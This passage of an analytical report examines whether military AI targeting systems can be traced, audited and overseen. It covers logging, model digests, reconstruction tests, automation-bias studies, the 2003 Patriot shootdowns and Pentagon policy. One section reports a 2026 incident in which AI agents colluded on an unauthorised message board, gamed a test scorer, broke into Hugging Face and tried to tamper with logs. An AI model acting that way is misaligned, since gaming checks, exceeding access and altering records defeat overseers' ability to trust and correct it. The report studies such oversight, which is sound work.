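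The Defense Innovation Board left the shortage of storage on small systems to future research, but storing a day's video on a drone is easier than archiving or transmitting it. Ten hours of video at 5 megabits per second comes to 180,000 megabits, or 22.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory card. But twenty drones recording this much every day produce 13.5 terabytes in a month, and sending one drone's daily video over a radio link of 1 megabit per second takes 50 hours. If the video stays on board until landing, it is lost if the enemy shoots the drone down.

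Video at five megabits per second is heavily compressed, so its pixels differ from those the camera captured. If the model received the camera's raw frames, replaying the compressed file may produce a different score. Ten hours of uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second would fill about 6.7 terabytes, far too much for a small drone. Engineers can instead feed the model the compressed video, so that it receives exactly what the drone saves. Or they can save a raw frame, about 6 megabytes, only when the model marks a vehicle. A hundred identifications would then take up about 620 megabytes, and the drone could send back the frame for an actual strike in under a minute.

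If a drone saves only those frames, it loses footage of the hostile vehicles that the model missed and of the road a minute earlier. It could also save a random sample of ordinary frames, so that auditors can check them for misses. Somebody would have to decide how long to keep all these frames, given that complaints about a strike may take years to reach an investigator.

### Names and digests

The log entry for the second truck identifies the software by a version number, 4.2.1, and the model by a digest. People assign the version number, so it identifies the right software only if they update it consistently. An engineer can fix a small bug and forget to change the number. The digest is computed from the model file, so it changes whenever the file does.

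This problem occurs in ordinary software. Rashid Azarang, an independent researcher, gives several examples in *From Traceability to Justifiability*. One organisation's records had the wrong release name for twelve releases in a row, although every digest in them was correct. A study he cites found that about 41% of changes to models' parameters on the largest public registry of AI models showed up in neither the name nor the documentation.

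A digest of the model file alone isn't enough either, because the same model behaves differently with different instructions, tools, retrieved data or settings. Together these make up the system's behavioural configuration, and an investigator would like one digest for all of it. Azarang looked for such a digest on 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models. He asked four questions about each, giving 188 answers, and distinguished between what a platform records by default, what it records if somebody turns on an extra feature, and what its documentation doesn't mention. A language model graded every answer from the public documentation, and a separate session graded them all again without seeing the first results.

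| Recorded by default | 20 software-release platforms | 27 model and agent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the software or model file | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Origin of builds, models or configurations | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of the behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

None of the 47 platforms recorded a digest of the behavioural configuration by default. Two offered one as an option, but it covered only part of the configuration. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms recorded a version name for most or all of the configuration by default. On one of these, an old version is a list of storage addresses, and someone can change what is stored there. On another, an administrator can send requests to a different model without creating a new version.

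These results describe documentation, and a platform may record more or less than its documentation says. AI produced both gradings, so they might miss the same things, and one person settled their disagreements. On the question about the behavioural configuration, the gradings disagreed about only four platforms. In each case, the first grading reported a default digest, which would have refuted the main finding if correct. Azarang expects platforms to add the missing digest eventually and plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

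The sample also contains no military systems, so a defence contractor may have built the log that investigators need. But the survey suggests that an army that buys ordinary commercial tools and keeps the default settings won't get one.

The gap may not matter much for the drone. Azarang points out that a digest of the software package covers everything if the model, instructions and tools are fixed and the system retrieves nothing while running. An image model that the army freezes before each flight comes close to this. A decision-support system built on a vendor's language model doesn't, and usually only the vendor has the evidence. Azarang quotes *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that serve their own models over the internet and seven that host models for others. None of them published anything that would let an outsider verify that the model it served was the one in its documentation.

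### Several systems, several logs

The truck model is rarely used alone. Its output may go to a program that combines it with radio intercepts, and then to another that ranks targets. Suppose a faulty position sensor places the second truck 300 metres west of where it was. The combining program then attributes a militia's radio call to that truck, and the ranking program moves the truck up the list. Every program has logged its own inputs and outputs correctly, but an investigator who reads only the truck model's log will not find the mistake.

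Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, describe this kind of failure in civilian settings such as smart cities, where a bad reading from one sensor can disrupt systems that seem unrelated to it. They propose records that follow data from system to system. These would show where an item came from, which organisation handled it, what each system did with it and which later decisions depended on it. An investigator could trace the strike back to the sensor, or start from the sensor and find every other strike its readings might have affected.

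Singh and colleagues describe two ways to collect such records. Programmers can write into each application what it should record, which keeps the log small but misses anything they didn't think of. Or the operating system can record all the data that moves between programs, including flows nobody planned, but the log is then enormous and confusing, and covers only the machines running that operating system. Neither method captures what a staff officer was thinking when she forwarded a file, so somebody has to write that down. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need a mixture. They proposed these ideas but didn't build or test a system.

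The programs may also belong to different armies or companies that won't share their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each owner publish a signed reference to its log entry, with a digest and a few harmless details. If a court later forces an ally to hand over the entry, the digest will show whether it matches the one referenced. Until then, investigators know that the entry exists and who holds it.

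### Proof without disclosure

An army may refuse to show outsiders its model, because an enemy who had the model could learn to fool it. A zero-knowledge proof partly solves this problem by convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the army might prove that the approved model gave the second truck a score above 0.80.

To do this, engineers rewrite the model as a long calculation C made up of additions and multiplications. The army then proves that it holds a secret w, the model's parameters, such that

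C(x, w) = y

where x is the input and y the output. The inspector sees x, y and a digest of the model, but not w. The army can hide the frame as well by making it part of the secret and publishing only its digest.

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, measured how long such proofs take. Their smallest model has 110 parameters and runs in about 5 millionths of a second. Proving one of its outputs took about half a second, roughly 100,000 times as long. For the largest, an image model with 3.5 million parameters, each proof took about 8 seconds on a good desktop computer. Checking a proof from one of the small models took a fraction of a second.

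Eight seconds is far too long for every frame of a video, but an army could keep the model and the frames and, when an inspector asks, produce proofs only for the identifications that led to an attack. Scaramuzza and colleagues also recommend full proofs for audits of this kind. They didn't test any model close to the size of a modern language model, so the method is more realistic for the drone than for a system that reads intelligence reports.

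The proof applies to a slightly rounded version of the model, with errors of up to about 0.1%. That is harmless at 0.83 but not at 0.8004. A more serious limitation is that the army could register one model and fly another, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. The proof shows only what the registered model does with a given input. They mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran their emissions software differently during tests. Closing the gap requires something on the drone, such as a secure chip that signs a record of which model is loaded, and the inspector then has to trust the chip.

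An inspector could use such proofs to check any rule the army can express as a calculation, such as "only the approved model marks targets" or "no identification below 0.80 reaches an officer". The officer's duty to take feasible precautions isn't that kind of rule. The proofs also can't show that the frame shows the road where the family died.

### An investigation that depended on logs

An incident in July 2026 shows what a large set of records can establish about an opaque system. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on computer security problems when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. OpenAI let three investigators from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in August in *Brief independent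 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The records made it possible to reconstruct much of what happened. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents, each in its own sealed-off computing environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days working out how to make the automatic scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Because an AI system may try to alter its own log, an army has to keep that log on a system the AI can't reach.

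The agents' reasons are less certain. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face became part of the agents' research into fooling the scorer. Part of the evidence for their aims is the reasoning they wrote down, and Young's experiments with planted hints show how often such text omits what influenced a model. The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks. They noticed no lying in its analysis, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

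In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk, METR's chief scientist, describes another weakness of the AI analysis. He found it "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. A credulous assistant can still count messages and put them in order, but it is a bad judge of motive because it tends to accept the agents' own accounts.

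METR has since called for deeper investigations, which it thinks could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They couldn't settle the second question from a log of what happened in July. They would have to run the same models under changed conditions, which is replay on a much larger scale than masking a pipe.

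Keeping good records also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, although the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months. An army would have at least as many reasons to restrict an investigation in this way.

### How to test a fielded system

To test whether a system can be reconstructed, an army could demand a reconstruction without warning. An outside team would choose 60 identifications that are at least six months old. It would find some of them through flight plans and missile stocks, so that events missing from the log could also be chosen. The unit would receive only the times and places.

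The unit's staff would have five days, a computer with no network connection and no help from the vendor. For each case, they would have to find the entry, match it to a digest that somebody outside the unit has held since the day of the event, load the same behavioural configuration, run the preserved frame and reproduce the recorded score to within 0.001. They would also have to show what was on the officer's screen. The team would then choose an object in the picture and ask for the score without it, which the unit couldn't provide if it had kept only the old results.

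If all 60 reconstructions succeed, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unit's identifications could not be reconstructed. The team should also change a few entries in a copy of the log beforehand and see whether the staff notice.

A language model may not give the same result when rerun, even if the army has kept everything it can. The army could then ask for the saved input, the retrieved documents and the distribution of answers over 200 reruns, and state in writing before fielding the system that investigators will get nothing more. If a vendor updates the model remotely and keeps no old versions, the system will fail at the first step because staff won't be able to load the model that was running on the day in question.

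## Can trained operators supply the understanding that records lack?

Even with a complete log and a successful replay, investigators get their answers months after the strike, while the officer has half a minute to judge the truck. The Pentagon's principle on traceability requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, which armed forces would normally try to provide through training. Whether training can provide it depends on what the officer is supposed to understand.

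### Three kinds of understanding

The first kind is knowing how the model works. A course can teach the officer that a neural network learns from examples, and that a score of 0.91 doesn't mean a 91% chance of being right unless somebody has checked. But it can't teach her how this model gets from the pixels to 0.91, because the instructors don't know. If an instructor told her that the model looks for guns, he might be wrong, and she might be less likely to check for a water tank.

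The second kind of understanding is knowing when the model fails. Training can provide this for an opaque system if someone has collected evidence of the failures. An instructor can tell an operator that 58% of identifications of vehicles with water tanks were wrong, and show her twenty examples. But the instructor can't teach her about a fault that hasn't been found, and if the vendor updates the model in March, what she learned in January may no longer be true.

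The third kind is knowing whether this particular output is right. She needs evidence about the truck that doesn't come from the model, such as a second camera angle or her own ability to recognise a water tank from above. Training can make her better at recognising objects from above and teach her whom to ask, but it can't provide a second camera angle or the time to use it.

A course could meet much of the Pentagon's requirement with the first kind alone. The US-led political declaration of 2023 is closer to what the officer needs. It says that personnel should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of military AI to make judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

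### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. In 2003 it classified the objects it tracked using rules written by people, so it should have been easier to understand than the truck model. Patriot crews still shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq that year, killing three people.

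The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards it. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should automatically reply, and received no answer. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired.

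The inquiry found that the crew was fully trained and had followed the rules for self-defence. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and that their installation had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused more on generic threats than on the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm.

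So the crew lacked much of the second kind of understanding, although in this case an instructor could have provided it in two sentences. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

The crew also had little evidence for judging this particular alarm. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had no codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew didn't know about. A better-trained Patriot crew might have hesitated. The inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.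 But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and if they had been right, waiting could have been fatal.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The second battery's report strengthened the operators' belief in the first, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024). Two sources that each make a mistake once in 100 cases will both be wrong once in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but may both be wrong once in 100 if they share the same fault. Two Patriot batteries watching the same aircraft may well share a fault, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed,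 and a course could teach operators why.

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Aviationist reports no discipline in the F/A-18 case either.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol in the war was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. But over 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one flight in 5,000, it would have raised about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real missiles. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt any single alarm. The committee also said there was often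 too little data to establish exactly what had failed, so the Patriot's records didn't make up for the crews' lack of understanding.

Most of the changes made or recommended afterwards concerned equipment and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and giving Tornado crews a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification and communications, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for Patriot operators, with new software, displays and training to support that control.

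*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. The Tornado case supports the first claim fairly well. The second claim is too strong for the Patriot, because an army can rewrite its doctrine and retrain its crews long after it has fielded the system.

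### The Navy's more manual approach

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on ships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used similar systems.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Can fire without human action | Yes, in one mode | Yes, in one mode |
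| Preferred practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar track |
| Training | Critics said it relied on "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction |

In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified aircraft. That approval added little, because training, doctrine and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War all encouraged operators to accept the system's output.

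The Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that Aegis had correctly identified as civilian. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from the nearby carrier Harry S. Truman.

The 1991 manual also shows how little manual control can achieve under pressure. If a contact doesn't answer the IFF signal, sailors following the manual should get as many aircraft as possible to look at it. If time is short, they must assume it is an enemy. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had only a minute, so it might well have fired under the Navy's rule too.

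The comparison can't establish which approach is safer. Ships and land batteries have different crews and face different threats, and there have been too few accidents to compare rates.

### Who follows bad advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by giving people wrong advice and seeing whether they follow it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more with some features hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

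After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. A control group received no recommendation.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated how often people changed their answers after AI advice, depending on what they knew about AI:

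| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. A short introduction to AI could therefore make officers rely on it more.

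But the experiment is only weak evidence for that. Nobody received AI training as part of it, so people with more AI background may have differed in other ways. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimates for the best-informed people are based on very few cases. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the adviser's.

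### What the West Point experiment adds

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The researchers looked at the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds and the civilians in 18.2%. This large difference gives some support to the view that military training helps.

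It is less clear that training in AI caused it. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes widely familiar, and the cadets took part three years later. Cadets may also differ from other students in ways that the adjustments missed. They were better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right against 52%. Kahn and colleagues, including Samotin, who works at West Point, acknowledge that they can't prove that training made the difference.

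The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures probably overstate how much people distrust AI. The paper counts 516 trials for the cadets, who would have received any AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds (236 cadets, five rounds each, four of the nine conditions), so the count seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

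The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system hasn't alerted them. An officer who never looks at the trucks the model leaves unmarked makes this error. The experiment also tested cadets, who had not yet served as officers, on a task that took only a few minutes. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

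### Losing the skill to check

The officer's best check on the model may be her own ability to read the picture. If the model marks vehicles for her all day, she gets less practice at finding them herself.

In a 2025 medical study, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. They included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

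The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Still, these were experienced doctors, and the comparison covered only about three months before and three months after the AI was introduced. Kahn and colleagues raise a similar concern about aviation in their 2024 study, noting that automation has made flying much safer but has also given pilots fewer chances to practise taking control in complicated situations.

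A clinic could reasonably accept some loss of skill among its doctors if the AI is always switched on and finds more growths than they ever did. The loss is a bigger problem for an army that relies on the officer to catch the model's mistakes, because she is losing the skill she needs to catch them.

### How much time an operator has

Trained operators need time to apply their understanding, and those using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, might have little time to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq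 war.

If those 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 50 to review and 72 seconds for each one. This calculation only illustrates the scale of the problem, because the figure of 1,000 is what the software can produce, while the figure of 20 describes the staff of one Army corps. Neither source reports that 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations in an hour.

If only five of the 20 people reviewed recommendations, each recommendation would get 18 seconds. To give each one ten minutes, the commander would need 167 reviewers, or she could keep the 20 and accept 120 recommendations an hour. A military that buys software to find targets faster is unlikely to want the lower rate.

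With 72 seconds, the officer can look carefully at the truck and perhaps at one other camera view, but she probably can't call the unit that saw families fetching water. She also has to do this 50 times an hour, which makes it hard to stay attentive even if she understands the system well. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested its Autopilot in 2016 and drove past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this wasn't a recommended use.

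### Whether better training, displays and procedures help

Defenders of human review can answer that the evidence so far comes only from operators whom armies trained badly and rushed. The Patriot crews had learned to trust the system, so their mistakes are poor evidence against a course that teaches officers to doubt it.

The cadets' results give this reply some support, though it is uncertain what caused them. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also provides some evidence about which training might work. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Teaching an officer to recognise vehicles may therefore protect her from over-relying on AI advice better than teaching her about neural networks, although the difference could reflect natural ability instead.

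Displays could show an operator how much confidence a particular output deserves, and the experiment on uncertainty that Marusich and colleagues cite suggests this helps. The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%).

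In the experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so neither description indicated how accurate it was. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were trusting a label they had no reason to doubt. An army that labelled the truck model "extensively tested" after testing it in another country would probably get the same trust. A calibrated display has to show error rates from conditions like the present ones, and somebody has to update those rates when the model changes.

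The evidence for slower procedures is weaker. The RAF inquiry judged that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But in those rounds people had less time and more features were hidden, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

How a procedure uses the time may matter more than how long it takes. Kahn and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a review which found that the most effective designs make people verify an output independently. In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice, which may be partly why so few followed wrong advice. The officer sees a red box around the truck before she has formed an opinion. An army could hide the box until she has recorded what she thinks the vehicle is. This would add a few seconds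 per truck and could also keep her in practice.

The same paper also quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the truck model is wrong once in 1,000 identifications, an officer who reviews 50 an hour will see one mistake every 20 hours on average, and she may well have stopped looking by then. To keep her alert, supervisors could plant known errors among the real identifications, as long as the software prevents anyone from firing on them.

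### How to test whether operators understand

In 2024, Kahn and colleagues recommended qualification standards for users of such systems. A written exam would be the cheapest, but it would mostly measure the first kind of understanding. An officer who can correctly define a neural network could still approve the strike on the water tank.

To test the second kind, examiners could show her 100 frames without the model's output, ask her how likely the model is to be wrong about each, and check her predictions against the output they had already recorded. Some frames should contain faults that the course covered, such as water tanks, and others should contain faults that it didn't. If she recognises only the first group, she has memorised a list, which will help her only with the faults on it.

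The third kind requires her to make decisions with the real screen, at the real pace and with whatever other sources she would have on duty. Examiners would record her opinion before and after she saw the model's output, and count only the cases where her first opinion differed from that output. In those cases, they would need to know how often she followed wrong advice, rejected wrong advice, followed correct advice and rejected correct advice. They should also include hostile vehicles that the model missed, to measure errors of omission.

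The number of identifications an officer rejects is very weak evidence of how well she catches mistakes. Suppose the model makes 1,000 identifications and 100 are wrong. An officer who rejects a fifth of them at random approves 720 correct ones and 80 wrong ones. Her 200 rejections would look like serious human control in an annual report, but 10% of the attacks she approves are still mistaken. Another officer rejects only 150 identifications, 60 of them wrong and 90 correct, and 4.7% of the attacks she approves are mistaken.

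Realistic tests are also long. If an officer catches all 30 wrong identifications in a test, examiners can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than about 10% of such cases. But if only 2% of the model's identifications are wrong, she has to review about 1,500 to see 30 errors, which takes 30 hours at 72 seconds each. Examiners could make errors more common, but she would then be more alert than she is at work. They could instead test 30 officers for one hour each and combine the results, but this would test the course and not any individual officer.

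To find out whether the course itself helps, the army would have to choose at random which officers take it first and give the same test to those still waiting. It should repeat the test after every significant update to the model. About every six months, it should also have the officers identify vehicles without the model, because a drop in those scores would show that they were losing the ability to check the model's work.

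## Are the records kept and checked in practice?

To test its officers, sample its logs or reconstruct an old identification, an army would need to take staff and time from programmes that are often already late. Few programme offices will volunteer, so someone needs the authority to order them to keep records, and someone independent needs to check those records. In the United States, most of the documents that cover such record-keeping and review are advisory.

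### Which rules bind

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the central document in May 2021. Department of War's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* summarises it. (The department has used that name since 2025, though only Congress can change the legal one.) Hicks reaffirmed the five ethical principles and added six tenets for putting them into practice:

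- governance, meaning structures for oversight and accountability
- warfighter trust, which includes training, testing and monitoring
- risk management while the department develops and buys a system
- requirements validation, meaning that responsible AI belongs in the list of what a system must do
- cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies
- a workforce that understands AI

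None of the six requires anyone to keep logs. A programme office that took them seriously would still have good records, because its requirements for the truck drone would include saving the frames, and somebody would keep checking the model's error rate after fielding. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction" and described it as something the department has signalled that people should implement.

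Later documents added detail but were not much more binding. A 2022 plan listed 64 efforts to carry out the tenets. In November 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates AI across the department, released an optional toolkit whose steps include "Log for Traceability" and "Detect via Continuous Monitoring". A 2025 guidebook on testing AI during development is also advisory, but the operational test office's December 2024 manual sets procedures for the programmes it covers.

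Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, does bind the department. Toh and Ayoub (2026) explain in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles, so the "traceable" principle is binding for weapons. The patrolling drone that attacks without approval would need the senior review, but the drone in the original truck strike would not, because an officer selected the target.

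Officials can also waive the directive's senior review for "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to report these waivers to the defence committees in Congress. In 2019 it disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that had changed. Toh and Ayoub also note that the standard for testing has softened. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that failures such as unintended attacks were minimal, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence".

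Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is also a memorandum, one of three that the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It is addressed to the senior leadership, the combatant commanders and the heads of defence agencies (Department of War, 2026). It creates a team to remove bureaucratic barriers and lets that team waive requirements not set by statute. The tenets and the toolkit are at most non-statutory requirements, and on paper the team might also be able to waive parts of the directive.

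| Document | Force | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Policy, which the directive makes binding for AI in weapons | Still guides the department's work |
| Six tenets, 2021 | Leadership guidance | The GAO measured programmes against them in October |
| Toolkit, 2023, and testing guidebook, 2025 | Advice | Optional from the start |
| Directive 3000.09, revised 2023 | Binding, with exemptions and waivers | In force in March |
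| AI strategy, January 2026 | Order from the secretary | Current, with speed as its priority |

A programme manager who has both the 2021 and 2026 memos can easily tell which one her superiors will ask about. President Trump's September 2026 executive order, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", has not changed her duties. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* relays a report that, under Marine Corps guidance, the rules on responsible use stay the same whatever the technology is called.

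A statute would be harder to waive. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (2026), a bill on the department's secure and accountable use of AI. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

### What the GAO found

The GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. It grew out of a provision in the Senate report on the 2025 defence bill, according to ExecutiveGov. The auditors surveyed officials responsible for 10 AI projects, including systems that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ, which carried NPR's story, gives the main answers:

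| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 |

Most of the officials also reported at least first steps towards following the tenets.

The answers show that these problems exist in the Pentagon, but they are poor evidence of how common the problems are. The GAO selected ten of more than 300 projects, and not at random. Even in a random sample of that size, three "don't knows" would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 11% to 60% across all projects, by the Wilson method.

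Czyz also said that some of the projects were at an early stage. That is a fair excuse for an official who doesn't yet know who will monitor the system in 2029, but a weaker one for the four projects with unaligned requirements, because programmes write their requirements early. If the requirements omit storage, the engineers may design a drone that can't keep its frames, and adding a memory card later means changing the hardware.

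The first row of the table may be good news, because a team that has identified risks has looked for them. The survey figures don't show whether the other four teams found no risks or never looked.

The clearest findings are about the people who are supposed to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. A working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. Officials said this was because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI and other work. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have eased.

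The Pentagon agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, and NPR got no answer when it asked for a date. Officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured, so the agreement may do little to improve staffing.

The GAO also asked Congress to order the Pentagon to act on older recommendations. One comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. The 2020 principle requires "relevant personnel" to understand the technology, and the department will struggle to show that they do if it can't list its AI staff.

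### Fewer people to check

Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon has also cut the offices that could check AI systems from outside the programmes. Their main example is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons under realistic conditions. They write that Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support.

Hegseth's memorandum of May 2025 cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, on the grounds that many of its functions were redundant and not required by law. War on the Rocks adds that he gave the office seven days to make the change. Toh and Ayoub report that the office oversees 268 weapons systems, which would be nearly six for each of the 46 staff. The armed services run the tests, but the office has to judge whether they were good enough, and that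 takes longer for an opaque model than for a new truck.

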